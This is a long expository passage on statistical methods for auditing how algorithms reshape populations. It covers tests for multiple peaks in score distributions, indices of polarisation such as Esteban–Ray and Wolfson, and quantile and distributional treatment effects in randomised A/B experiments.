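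Rounding scores can make the dip test wrongly report more than one peak. Under the test's definition, a one-peaked distribution can have a concentration of people at one exact score, its peak, and nowhere else. If scores are whole numbers, the dip is at least half the share of people at the second most common score. In the normal city, about 3.1% of people have each of the most common whole-number scores, so the dip is at least 0.015. The 5% critical value is roughly 0.48/√n, which falls to 0.015 at about 1,000 people. With a larger sample, the test will tend to report more than one peak, even though the rounded scores rise to a single peak and then fall.

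Survey scales can be especially misleading for the dip test because all the responses fall on a few values. Suppose 40% of respondents choose the middle of five answers, 20% choose each answer next to it, and 10% choose each end. This distribution has a single peak, but its dip is at least 0.1, which is significant with as few as 30 respondents. Adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each answer before testing is a simple remedy. This spreads the responses at each value evenly over an interval, and the result has one peak if the counts rise to a single maximum and then fall.

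The bimodality coefficient can also be misleading on survey scales. Pfister and colleagues constructed two sets of 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 11. One set had a single peak and a long tail, and the other was similar but had a clear second peak. Both exceeded the cut-off for bimodality, but the one-peaked set had the higher coefficient.

### Several attributes at once

Two clusters may be visible only when the analyst looks at several attributes together. Suppose two equal clusters are 1.8 standard deviations apart in income and 1.8 in savings, and the two attributes are independent within each cluster. Income and savings each have one peak when plotted separately, but along the diagonal that combines them, the clusters are 2.5 standard deviations apart, which is enough to produce two peaks.

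One approach is to search for the direction in which the data look most divided and test the scores along it. Some direction will look divided by chance, so the search can produce false alarms. To guard against this, *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* repeats the whole search on simulated normal data with the same variances and correlations. A direction counts only if it stands out from the simulated results and also passes a dip or Silverman test. *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (2023) uses many random projections instead of searching for the best one.

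The *folding test*, which Siffer and co-authors introduced in 2018, can handle several dimensions without projections. On a single scale, it folds the population at a chosen point, replacing each score with its distance from that point. Folding halfway between two camps puts one on top of the other, so the variance drops sharply. The test divides the variance after folding by the variance before, then divides the result by the same ratio for a flat distribution, which is 1/4. A value below 1 indicates more than one peak. The value is 1.45 for the normal city, 0.58 for the evenly split city and 0.59 for the city with the small low group.

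Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on the Folding Test of Unimodality*, examine a case where the folding test fails. If a third of people are at each end of a scale and a third are in the middle, folding at the centre joins the two ends but leaves them separate from the middle group. The variance falls only to a third of its original value, which gives a test statistic of 1.33, and even the best folding point gives 1. They therefore fold the data a second time if the first fold doesn't detect multiple peaks. In this example, the second fold brings the two remaining groups together and the variance drops to zero. In simulations on a single scale, their test detected multiple peaks in four populations where the original test had missed them.

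However, variance can drop a lot without there being a second peak. One of the populations Becquart and colleagues simulated joins a normal cluster to a long flat stretch. It has one peak by the usual definition and according to the dip test, but more than one according to both folding tests. They note that someone looking for clusters might prefer the folding tests' result.

### Choosing a test

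The choice depends mainly on what kind of split would matter and how the scores were recorded. An auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Plot the scores at several bandwidths and check whether they are rounded or are percentile ranks. Spread rounded scores out before using the dip test. Percentile ranks are flat whatever happened to the population, so use the underlying scores instead.
2. To look for two camps of similar size, use the dip test. It rarely raises a false alarm, and its weakness with small clusters matters less here.
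3. To look for a small, distant group, use Silverman's test with the correction, and count how many people fall below the scores that matter. The count can reveal a low group even if it has no peak.
4. To look for two kinds of people whether or not there is a trough between them, compare mixtures using BIC. If the data are skewed, also try components that allow for skewness, since two normal curves may only be describing a tail.
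5. Use the bimodality coefficient, if at all, as a quick screen, and look at the plot before drawing a conclusion from it.

The auditor should choose the main test before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting whichever is significant raises the false alarm rate above the stated 5%. It also helps to simulate the smallest split that would matter, using the real sample size, and count how often the test detects it. If the test detects it only one time in five, a negative result is weak evidence against a split of that size.

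A negative result never proves that a population has one peak. Every test misses some real splits. In an extreme case, the dip test failed in all 500 samples with a 5% cluster. Even a population that does have one peak may contain a group that a rule has treated very differently. In one version of Conger and colleagues' model, for example, the people who moved up formed only a shoulder on the main peak.

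## How can the degree of polarisation be measured?

A test for two peaks gives only a yes or no answer. Someone who monitors a scoring system also needs an index that shows whether the population is more divided than it was last year. In 1994, the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray argued that polarisation is different from inequality, and that measures of spread, including the variance, which is the obvious choice of index, can move in the opposite direction from polarisation.

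Suppose a population consists of four equal groups at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some scale. The two lower groups then merge at 1.5 and the two upper groups at 3.5. The population was evenly spread but now forms two camps with nobody between them, and most people would call it more divided.

| | Groups at 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Groups at 1.5 and 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 3 | 2 |
| Variance | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.20 |
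| Distance between the averages of the two halves | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation inside each half | 0.5 | 0 |
| Esteban–Ray index (α = 1) | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| Wolfson index | 0.15 | 0.20 |

An analyst who monitored the variance or the *Gini coefficient* would report less division. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, is the average gap between two randomly chosen people divided by twice the mean.

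### Identification and alienation

Esteban and Ray start from how people feel about one another. People identify with those in the same position and feel alienated from those further away, and antagonism needs both. Their index adds up the antagonism over all pairs of people:

$$P = \sum_i\sum_j \pi_i^{1+\alpha}\,\pi_j\,|y_i-y_j|$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the share of people in group i and $y_i$ is the group's position. The distance $|y_i-y_j|$ represents alienation, and the extra factor $\pi_i^{\alpha}$ represents identification, which grows with the size of one's own group. If α is zero, this factor equals 1 and the index is the average gap between two people, as in the Gini coefficient.

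In the example, the merger doubles the size of everyone's group, which multiplies identification by 2^α, but it also reduces the average gap from 1.25 to 1. The index therefore rises only if 2^α is more than 1.25, so α must be above 0.32. With a smaller α, the index falls, just as the variance does.

Esteban and Ray used axioms about populations with three groups to limit the choice of α. Polarisation should rise when two small neighbouring groups far from a large one merge, when a middle group that is already closer to the smaller outer group moves further towards it, and when people leave the middle in equal numbers for the two ends. They also required that enlarging two populations by the same factor should not change which is more polarised. These conditions allow any α above zero and up to about 1.6.

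*Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, 2025) shows that the index can fall even when a middle class splits up and joins the extremes. With three equal groups at 0, 1 and 2, and α = 1, the index is 0.296. If half of the middle group moves to 0.1 and the other half to 1.9, the index falls to 0.276, because it treats people at 0 and 0.1 as separate groups. If the two halves moved all the way to 0 and 2, the index would rise to 0.5. The result can therefore depend on how the analyst rounds the data.

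Crespo and Raventós-Pujol trace part of the problem to an assumption in the original proof that groups can be arbitrarily small, even smaller than one person. Without that assumption, the axioms also permit indices in which alienation grows faster than distance, for instance with its square. Squaring the distances makes the index rise from 0.444 to 0.527 in this example, as it should. The index is still sensitive to rounding, however, because moving the last tenth of a point would take it from 0.527 to 1.

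### From groups to a continuous scale

Credit scores and incomes rarely come in ready-made groups. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, therefore replaced the size of a person's group with the density f at that person's position:

$$P_\alpha = \int\!\!\int f(x)^{1+\alpha} f(y)\,|x-y|\,dy\,dx$$

Their axioms use symmetric, one-peaked blocks of people. Squeezing a single block towards its centre must not raise polarisation. With three evenly spaced blocks, squeezing the outer two must not lower polarisation. With four, sliding the inner two outwards must raise it. Together with the condition on population size, these axioms restrict α to between 0.25 and 1.

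The upper limit on α is 1, because above that the index would rise as everyone drew together. A squeeze that halves every distance also doubles every density, so it multiplies the index by 2^α/2. At α = 1 the index doesn't change, so every normal population has the same polarisation, whatever its standard deviation, and an analyst wouldn't detect a change if everyone in a city moved halfway to the average. Duclos and colleagues don't think a good measure must have this property, and they prefer to report results for several values of α.

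The lower limit comes from the three blocks. Squeezing the outer two reduces the distances inside them, so identification has to count for enough to offset that reduction.

An analyst can estimate the index from a sample by averaging $\hat f(y)^\alpha\,\hat a(y)$ over the people in it, where $\hat f$ is a kernel density estimate and $\hat a(y)$ is the average distance from y to everyone else. The result depends on the choice of bandwidth, as it does in the search for peaks. Duclos and colleagues also derived standard errors, so the analyst can check whether a change is larger than chance would produce.

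They applied the index to household incomes in 21 countries around 1990. The Czech Republic had the lowest Gini coefficient but only the eleventh-lowest polarisation at α = 1. The United States had the third-highest Gini coefficient but the ninth-lowest polarisation. Britain was about as unequal as the United States (0.338 against 0.339) but more polarised (0.172 against 0.155). British incomes had a clear peak at 40% of the mean, whereas the American density was nearly flat between 25% and 125% of the mean.

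### Distance from the median

Another family of indices came from a debate about whether the American middle class was shrinking. The economist Lester Thurow had counted households with incomes between 75% and 125% of the median and found that their share fell from 28.2% in 1967 to 23.7% in 1983. Other researchers chose other limits, and any choice is arbitrary.

Foster and Wolfson (1992), in *Polarization and the Decline of the Middle Class*, look for comparisons that hold whatever the limits are. They rank people by income, take a range around the median person, and calculate the average distance from the median of the people in it. If this average distance is at least as large in one population as in another for every range, and larger for some, the first population is unambiguously more polarised. By this standard, the evenly split city is more polarised than the normal one, even though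 its most extreme scores are closer to the median.

When neither population is ahead for every range, an index has to decide. Theirs, usually named after Wolfson, is

$$P_W = (G_B - G_W)\,\frac{\mu}{m}$$

where μ is the mean and m the median. $G_B$ is the Gini coefficient that would remain if everyone in each half of the population had that half's average income, and $G_W$ is the rest of the overall Gini coefficient, which comes from differences within the halves. Inequality between the halves raises the index and inequality within them lowers it. In the opening example, $G_B$ stays at 0.2 while $G_W$ falls from 0.05 to zero.

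Esteban and Ray (2010), in *Comparing Polarization Measures*, point out that Wolfson's index measures *bipolarisation*, the movement towards two poles, whereas theirs allows any number. If a flat population gathers into several equally spaced clusters, their index always rises. Wolfson's rises if the number of clusters is even and falls if it is odd, because an odd number puts a cluster at the median. (They also print Wolfson's index at half the size given here, so values from different papers may not be comparable.)

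The choice of index can reverse a conclusion about polarisation. Hoffmann and Kassouf (2025), in *Measuring and Mismeasuring Income Polarization*, take five people with incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and move one unit from the fourth to the second, which leaves incomes of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Wolfson's index falls from 0.133 to 0.053, while the Esteban–Ray index, with incomes divided by their mean, rises from 0.107 to 0.149. It would be a mistake to interpret this rise as a shrinking middle class, because it comes from a new peak in the middle. Hoffmann and Kassouf report that researchers made this mistake with Brazilian data, where many incomes cluster at the minimum wage, especially in years when it is a round number. A scoring rule that makes applicants bunch at a cut-off could lead to the same mistake.

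Wolfson's index needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 2.5 to every position in the opening example would double the median and halve the index, even though nobody moved relative to anyone else. That makes sense for incomes, since a gap of 1,000 dollars matters less among the rich, but not for political opinions. If the opinion scale runs from −1 to 1 and the median is zero, the index is undefined.

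### Separating a shift from a change of shape

A decision rule often raises or lowers scores overall and changes the shape of their distribution at the same time. The statisticians Mark Handcock and Martina Morris developed *relative distributions* to separate these effects. Each new score gets the rank it would have had in the old population. If the distribution has not changed, a fifth of the new scores fall in each fifth of the old distribution.

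Suppose last year's scores were those of the normal city. This year, half the people cluster around 43 and half around 67, with a standard deviation of 5 in each cluster, so the median has risen from 50 to 55.

| Share of scores in each fifth of last year's distribution | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's scores | 11% | 28% | 11% | 6% | 44% |
| Last year's scores plus 5 points (shift only) | 11% | 15% | 19% | 23% | 32% |
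| This year's scores minus 5 points (shape only) | 29% | 19% | 4% | 19% | 29% |

The first row looks like a general improvement with some irregularities. The last row, where the medians match, shows that the population has moved from the middle towards both ends.

Handcock and Morris summarise the last row with an index of *median relative polarisation*, 4E|r − ½| − 1, where r is a person's rank in the old distribution after the adjustment. It is 0 if the shape hasn't changed, positive if people have moved outwards and negative if they have moved inwards. Here it is 0.23. Hoffmann and Kassouf object that the index captures only the gap between the upper and lower halves. If everyone starts at one of two points and each group then spreads out evenly around its point, the index stays at 0 as long as the groups don't overlap. This is a good reason not to rely on the index alone, but the full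 relative distribution would still show the spread within each group.

The adjustment can either add the same amount to everyone's value or multiply everyone's value by the same factor, and this choice can change the result. In Hoffmann and Kassouf's data for Brazil, median household income rose by 71% after inflation between 2001 and 2014. With addition, the index is +0.21, which suggests growing polarisation, as two earlier papers reported. With multiplication, it is −0.13, which suggests falling polarisation, and Wolfson's index also fell, from 0.279 to 0.210.

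Hoffmann and Kassouf consider only the second method valid for incomes, since doubling everyone's income shouldn't count as polarisation. Adding is better for a credit score or an opinion scale, because the zero is arbitrary.

### When is the variance good enough?

Researchers who study social networks and recommender systems often define polarisation as the variance of opinions. In 2018, for example, Cameron Musco, Christopher Musco and Charalampos Tsourakakis used the sum of squared distances from the average opinion, which is the variance times the number of people, to work out which network of links would keep polarisation and disagreement low. This measure is appealing partly because sums of squares are easy to work with in linear models like theirs, in which each person settles on a weighted average of their own initial opinion and the current opinions of the people they are linked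 to.

But suppose a platform links people at 1 only with people at 2, and people at 3 only with people at 4. The stronger the links, the closer the first pair of groups comes to merging at 1.5 and the second at 3.5. The variance falls from 1.25 towards 1, so by this definition the platform has reduced polarisation, even though it has created two filter bubbles. If influence is mutual, no pattern of links in this model can raise the variance above its initial value, because averaging only draws opinions together. A study that uses the model can still compare networks, and the variance will correctly be lower where links between the two sides bring them closer, but it can't be used to detect that each side has become more uniform.

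The variance comes close to meeting Esteban and Ray's requirements. In Crespo and Raventós-Pujol's wider family of indices, the index with α = 0 and squared distances is exactly twice the variance. It satisfies the axioms about a middle group moving outwards and about people leaving the middle for the ends, and fails only the axiom about neighbouring groups merging.

Variance is a defensible measure of polarisation when clustering can't change or doesn't matter. In the cases that Lanzetti and colleagues solved, normally distributed opinions stay normal, so the variance describes everything except the average. If two camps have fixed sizes and everyone within each camp agrees, the variance depends only on the distance between them. A variance close to the maximum on a bounded scale is also informative, because it occurs only when people are near both ends. Variance is misleading when opinions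 within camps converge, when a few people move very far out, or when a population spreads evenly and the researcher reports it as a split.

Some measures have similar names but behave differently. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, Flache and Macy used the variance of the *distances between pairs of people*, not of the opinions themselves. In the opening example, the variance of distances rises from 0.94 to 1.00 because the merger leaves pairs either in full agreement or far apart.

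### Nine meanings of one word

Bramson, Grim and colleagues, in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine things researchers mean by polarisation. Four describe the population as a whole: how far apart the most extreme people are, how widely people are dispersed, how little of the scale they occupy, and whether empty stretches separate the occupied parts. The other five concern groups: how many there are, how little they overlap, how far apart their averages are, how closely their members agree, and how equal they are in size.

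Several of these measures move in different directions in the opening example. The extremes come closer together and dispersion falls, but agreement within the camps rises and people occupy less of the scale. The distance between the averages of the two halves doesn't change.

The three example cities, which all have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 13, show how much the indices can disagree. For the table, the index of Duclos and colleagues is calculated from scores divided by their mean, then halved so that α = 0 would give the Gini coefficient. The *m-value* is the sum of all the rises and falls between neighbouring bars of a histogram, divided by the height of the tallest bar. *SimPol* (2026), which simulates political beliefs in European countries, gives the m-value as 2 for a single peak and 4 for two equal peaks, with about 2.4 as a rough threshold for two peaks. The values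 below assume very narrow bars and no sampling noise.

| | Normal | Even split | Small low group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.118 |
| Duclos–Esteban–Ray, α = 0.25 | 0.139 | 0.156 | 0.124 |
| Duclos–Esteban–Ray, α = 1 | 0.138 | 0.204 | 0.202 |
| Wolfson | 0.061 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| Variance of distances between pairs | 123 | 118 | 198 |
| m-value | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

Four of the six measures rate the even split as clearly more polarised than the normal city, as expected. The Gini coefficient barely distinguishes them, and the variance of distances puts the even split lower. The measures disagree about the city with the small low group. It is the least polarised of the three by Wolfson's index, because most people are close to the median. At α = 1 it is almost level with the even split, because nine-tenths of its people are tightly packed and that setting gives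 high density a lot of weight. By the variance of distances, it is by far the most polarised.

All of these results are calculated correctly. The low group is further from the majority (40 points) than the two camps are from each other (24 points), but the low group is smaller than the majority, while the two camps are equal in size. Anyone ranking the two cities has to decide how much distance matters relative to equality of size.

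*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) also found that measures of polarisation can disagree. It applied six of them to simulated societies of language-model agents with different mixes of personality. Agreeable agents produced a higher bimodality coefficient, but a measure of whether agents followed others with similar opinions hardly changed under any condition. The bimodality coefficient was also correlated with how extreme opinions were (0.55), so it added little to the other measures, and it was undefined when a society reached complete agreement.

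*Quantifying Polarization* (2025) compared several measures on artificial data and found that each gave a distribution and its mirror image the same score. Wolfson's index lacks this symmetry. Flipping the city with the small low group, so that the small group is at the top, raises the index from 0.031 to 0.035 because the median is lower.

Another way to judge an index is to ask people. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) compares a new index with existing ones on all of the roughly 4.6 million ways to distribute 100 people over a five-point scale, and then with experts' ratings. According to the paper, one existing index, which comes from a regression on such ratings, has theoretical limitations when many people cluster at the extremes, where a measure of polarisation matters most. Foster and Wolfson cite an older international survey in which most students thought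 that moving money from a richer to a poorer person on the same side of the median raised inequality. Such a transfer lowers economists' measures of inequality but raises Wolfson's index.

### Choosing an index

If the relevant groups are already known, it is better to measure the relations between them directly than to infer groups from the shape of a distribution. For example, *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) defines polarisation as a property of relations between groups and estimates it for 92 countries.

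When the groups are unknown, Wolfson's index is suitable for measuring how far incomes have split into two camps away from a shared middle. For scores or opinions, the same comparison between and within halves can be divided by the length of the scale instead of the median. If there could be three or more camps, the index of Duclos and colleagues is more appropriate, but a ranking is reliable only if it holds for every α from 0.25 to 1. In either case, it helps to also report the distance between the camps, the spread inside them and their sizes. *SimPol* likewise treats the different measures as complementary diagnostics rather than interchangeable definitions of one quantity.

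These indices are poor at detecting a small group that has fallen behind. Duclos and colleagues designed theirs to predict strikes, demonstrations and revolts, which take large numbers of people, and deliberately left out what an isolated individual might do. If the low group in the third city shrinks from 10% of the population to 1%, the index at α = 1 drops from 0.202 to 0.145, close to the 0.138 it would be with no low group at all. The remaining 1% are still far below everyone else, but the antagonism they themselves feel makes up less than a thousandth of the total.

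## How can a change in the distribution be traced to the algorithm?

An index can show that a population is more divided than it was last year, but incomes, opinions and credit scores change for many reasons besides a new scoring rule. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006), in *What Mean Impacts Miss*, give an example from the American welfare reform of 1996. Two economists compared the whole distribution of family income, relative to needs, before and after the reform, and found increases at all but the very lowest percentiles. But the economy was also strong in those years, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from the reform's.

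A randomised experiment can show whether an algorithm changed the distribution. If a company randomly assigns people to the old or new version of the algorithm, both groups experience the same economy and news, so any difference between their distributions beyond what chance would produce comes from the algorithm. Technology companies routinely run such experiments, known as *A/B tests*, but the usual analysis compares only the two means.

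### Comparing two whole distributions

Let $F_0$ be the cumulative distribution of scores under the old algorithm and $F_1$ the one under the new. The *quantile treatment effect* (QTE) is the difference between the same quantile in the two groups, and the *distributional treatment effect* (DTE) is the difference between the two cumulative curves at the same score:

$$\text{QTE}(q) = F_1^{-1}(q) - F_0^{-1}(q) \qquad\qquad \text{DTE}(y) = F_1(y) - F_0(y)$$

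On a graph of the two curves, the QTE is the horizontal gap at height q, measured in points, and the DTE is the vertical gap at score y, measured as a share of people.

Suppose each group consists of five equal parts, with everyone in a part on the same score.

| | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
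| New algorithm | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 50 |
| Quantile effect | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +10 | 0 |

The average effect is zero, but the lower quantiles fall and the upper ones rise. A lender that refuses everyone below 25 would refuse nobody in the first group and 20% of the second, so the DTE at 25 is +20 percentage points. At 62, the DTE is −20 points, because 80% of the first group and 60% of the second score 62 or below.

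### Welfare reform in Connecticut

Bitler and colleagues used quantile effects to re-examine Jobs First, a welfare programme that Connecticut tested in a randomised experiment from 1996. The experiment put 2,396 cases into the new programme and kept 2,407 under the old rules. Under the old rules, benefits shrank as a woman's earnings rose. Under Jobs First, she kept the full benefit until her earnings reached the poverty line and then lost all of it. The new programme also stopped benefits after 21 months, though many women got exemptions or extensions.

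Economic theory predicts that these rules will lead some women to work more and others to work less. A woman without a job has more reason to take one, since she can keep both her earnings and her benefit. A woman earning slightly too much to qualify has a reason to work less. In the first seven quarters, earnings followed this pattern. Jobs First had no effect on most quantiles below the median, because about half the quarterly observations in both groups were zero. It raised earnings between the 49th and 82nd percentiles and lowered them between the 88th and 97th, though the evidence for the fall was weak.

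After the time limit began to take effect, Jobs First raised average income by only $14 a quarter, compared with an average of $2,733 under the old rules. The average effect was small because negative and positive effects at different points in the distribution largely offset each other. The quantile effects were zero for the lowest 18 percentiles, negative for the next 24, and mostly positive in the upper half, ranging from about −$300 to +$300. Tested individually, ten were significantly negative and 25 significantly positive.

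Bitler and colleagues found that comparing averages within subgroups would not have revealed this, although many evaluations of welfare programmes assume it would, because quantile effects varied far more within the usual subgroups than average effects varied between them. In later work, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes simulated earnings as if the programme had changed them by the same amount for everyone in a subgroup, and the simulation reproduced the observed quantile effects poorly. Subgroups work better when a researcher knows which characteristic matters, as past business performance did in the Kenyan experiment.

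### A test on 4.3 million viewers

*Efficient and Scalable Estimation of Distributional Treatment Effects with Multi-Task Neural Networks* (Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment on ABEMA, a Japanese streaming service. For four weeks, 4,311,905 users saw either a promotion for a 46-minute comedy programme or an advertisement at the top of the app's screen. The promotion raised average viewing time by 0.0145 minutes, or 5.9%. The average could have risen because more people started watching, or because existing viewers watched for longer.

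The DTE helped distinguish these possibilities. In the promotion group, fewer people watched nothing and more watched for each length of time above zero, with the largest increase among those who watched only briefly. So the promotion mainly persuaded people to try the programme, and many of them soon stopped. ABEMA tested a promotion rather than a ranking algorithm, but the calculation would be the same.

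Quantile effects would have been nearly useless. The figures imply that users in the advertisement group watched for about 15 seconds on average, so at most a quarter of them could have watched for a minute or more. Most quantiles would therefore be at or near zero in both groups. The DTE is better suited to outcomes with many identical values, while the QTE is easier to interpret for incomes or delays.

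Even with millions of users, estimates for rare outcomes are noisy. *Regression adjustment* reduces the noise by using what the company knew about people before the experiment. For each score y, a model predicts from a person's earlier data X the probability $\hat\gamma_y(X)$ of ending at or below y. The estimate for a group of $n_1$ people in an experiment with n people altogether is then

$$\hat F_1(y) = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{group}}\left(\mathbf 1\{Y_i\le y\}-\hat\gamma_y(X_i)\right)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{everyone}}\hat\gamma_y(X_i)$$

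where the indicator **1** is 1 if the person's score is at or below y and 0 otherwise. Suppose 6% of the new algorithm's group score below 25. From their earlier records, the model expected 5% of this group to do so, but only 4.5% of everyone in the experiment. By chance, the group contained slightly too many people who were likely to do badly, and the adjusted estimate is 6 − 5 + 4.5 = 5.5%. To avoid flattering the model, the analyst trains it on one part of the data and makes predictions for another.

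If the model predicts poorly, the adjusted estimate stays noisy but isn't biased, because random assignment gives both groups the same expected predictions. Hirata and colleagues trained one neural network to predict the probabilities for all scores at once. This helps in the tails, where a separate model for each score would have few examples to learn from. On ABEMA, the adjustment reduced standard errors by up to 16%, equivalent to having about 40% more users, though the reduction was small for the share of people who watched nothing. In an experiment on household water use, it reduced standard errors by up to 30%.

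### How many people were harmed?

A change in a quantile can differ from the change in any one person's score, because people can change places in the ranking. The two rows in the five-part example could arise in several ways. If everyone keeps their place, people who would have scored 30 now score 20, those who would have scored 40 now score 35, and 40% of people are worse off. If everyone in the lowest four fifths moves up one place, to 35, 50, 65 and 80, and the people who would have scored 70 drop to 20, only 20% are worse off, but each of them loses 50 points. If the people who would have scored 30 jump to 80 and everyone else moves down one place, 80% are worse off.

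No amount of data from this experiment could distinguish these cases, because each person receives only one version of the algorithm. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derives the tightest limits the data allow on the share of people harmed. For scores, the smallest possible share is the highest value of the DTE, here 20%. The largest is 100% minus the DTE's greatest drop below zero, here 80%. If the two curves are identical, the share could be anywhere from zero to almost 100%, since nearly everyone could lose a little while a few people jump from the bottom to the top.

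The limits are easier to derive for outcomes that are either success or failure. Suppose half of people succeed with the algorithm and half succeed without it. Perhaps it affects nobody, or perhaps it helps every person who would have failed and harms every person who would have succeeded. The share harmed can be anything from 0 to 50%. In general, if a share $p_0$ succeed without the algorithm and $p_1$ with it, then

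$$\max(p_0-p_1,\,0)\ \le\ \text{share harmed}\ \le\ \min(p_0,\,1-p_1)$$

The lower limit holds because the success rate can't fall by more than the share of people harmed. The upper limit holds because everyone harmed belongs both to the group that would succeed without the algorithm and to the group that would fail with it, so the harmed can't outnumber either group.

Analysts often avoid this problem by assuming that everyone keeps their rank, so that the person at the 10% quantile under one algorithm would also be there under the other. The QTE is then that person's own gain or loss. Bitler and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. In the theory behind Jobs First, a woman who cuts her hours to qualify for benefits can fall below another who used to earn less. Ranks also changed a great deal in the opinion model described earlier. Even if ranks change, a fall in any quantile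 means the treatment must have made some people worse off.

Data on the same people over time narrow the limits, because a person's past helps predict how they would have done without the algorithm. Suppose that half the population succeeded last month and half failed, and that without the algorithm, 90% of those who succeeded and 10% of those who failed would succeed this month. An analyst can calculate the limits within each group and average the results.

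| | Succeeded last month | Failed last month | Everyone | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the algorithm | 90% | 10% | 50% | |
| Success with it, case 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0–10% |
| Success with it, case 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20–30% |

Without the earlier data, the share of people harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 50% in both cases. The data prove that in the second case the algorithm harmed at least a fifth of people, although the average effect is zero. If past data predicted with certainty what would happen without the algorithm, the lower and upper limits would be equal and the analyst would know the exact share.

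Real data are less helpful than this. Kallus reanalysed a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with job counselling from a public or a private provider, and counted who found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average, so a government might have adopted it, especially if it saved money. The jobseekers' recorded characteristics predicted their outcomes only weakly, but still raised the lower limit above zero, which shows that the switch would leave some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work. It is still impossible to identify them individually.

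### Watching the whole distribution after launch

Many companies first release a software update to a small random group and compare it with a group that keeps the old version. In such tests, Netflix engineers monitor outcomes such as the delay between pressing play and the start of a video. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) explain in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that an update could leave the average delay unchanged but produce more very long delays, which the engineers consider a serious fault even if they are infrequent. Because the mean can miss such changes, Netflix built tools to estimate quantile effects across all its experiments, according to *Success Stories from a Democratized Experimentation Platform* (2020).

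Two common distances measure how far apart the curves are. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is the largest vertical gap between them, which is the largest DTE in either direction. The Wasserstein distance is the average size of the QTE, ignoring its sign. In the five-part example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 20 percentage points and the Wasserstein distance is 6 score points.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances respond differently when a small group falls far behind. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 45 and 55, and an update lowers 1% of them by 40 points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1 percentage point, and would be the same if those scores had fallen by only 20. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 points, and would be 0.2 for the smaller fall. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone produces an average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 4 percentage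 points and an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.14 points, so only the Wasserstein distance could reveal the 40-point fall. But in a population as spread out as the normal city, chance produces a Wasserstein distance of about 0.75 points, which would hide the same change. An analyst can estimate what chance produces by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the distance each time.

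Engineers also want to know about a fault immediately, so they check repeatedly as data arrive. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false alarm rate only if the analyst uses it once. For a standard comparison of means, checking accumulating data ten times raises the rate to about 19%. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, derived a band around the cumulative curve that remains valid however often anyone checks. With 95% probability, the true curve stays inside the band at every score and at every moment. The band is about twice as wide as one designed for a single check.

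Lindon and colleagues put such a band around each group's curve and raise an alarm when the bands separate at any point. In one case, the method detected longer delays about 65 seconds after the test began, whereas Netflix's earlier approach would have taken half an hour or more. Detection can be this fast only when outcomes arrive within seconds, and a lender would still have to wait months or years for loans to default.

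If the test raises no alarm, it stops once the band around the difference between the curves is narrow enough to rule out a gap larger than a chosen tolerance. The tolerance matters for small groups, because a tolerance of 1 percentage point would allow an update that made the service unusable for almost one user in a hundred.

### How many people does it take?

For a single look, the width of the band comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With n people, the true cumulative curve lies within

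$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the observed one at every score, with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,000 people and α = 0.05, that is ±4.3 percentage points. If 1% of the sample score below 25, the true share could be anything up to 5.3%. Because of the square root, halving the width takes four times as many people.

The table gives the number of people needed for a margin of ±0.5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

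| What the analyst wants to know | People needed |
|---|---|
| The share below one cut-off chosen in advance, if it is about 1% | 1,500 |
| The whole cumulative curve, one look | 74,000 |
| The whole curve, checked continuously | More than 300,000 |
| The difference between two whole curves, one look | 351,000 in each group |

The first row is so much smaller because a rare outcome has little random variation. The estimated share of people below a very low score can't be far off in either direction, but the band must have the same width everywhere, and that width suits the middle of the distribution. Methods that test the whole curve are therefore good at detecting unexpected changes but poor at detecting small groups in the tails.

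Suppose the share of people below 25 doubles from 1% to 2%. An analyst who had chosen that cut-off in advance would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With Lindon and colleagues' formula for a single comparison of whole curves, a gap of 1 percentage point isn't significant until each group has about 88,000 people. It makes sense to use both methods, testing a few cut-offs that matter, such as the score at which a lender refuses applicants, and using the band to catch changes nobody expected.

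### When the two groups affect each other

All these methods assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which algorithm other people get. Suppose 200 people compete for 100 jobs, and half of them get an AI assistant that improves their applications. If 60 people with the assistant and 40 without it are hired, the experiment shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But if everyone had the assistant, there would still be 100 jobs, and the gain would be zero.

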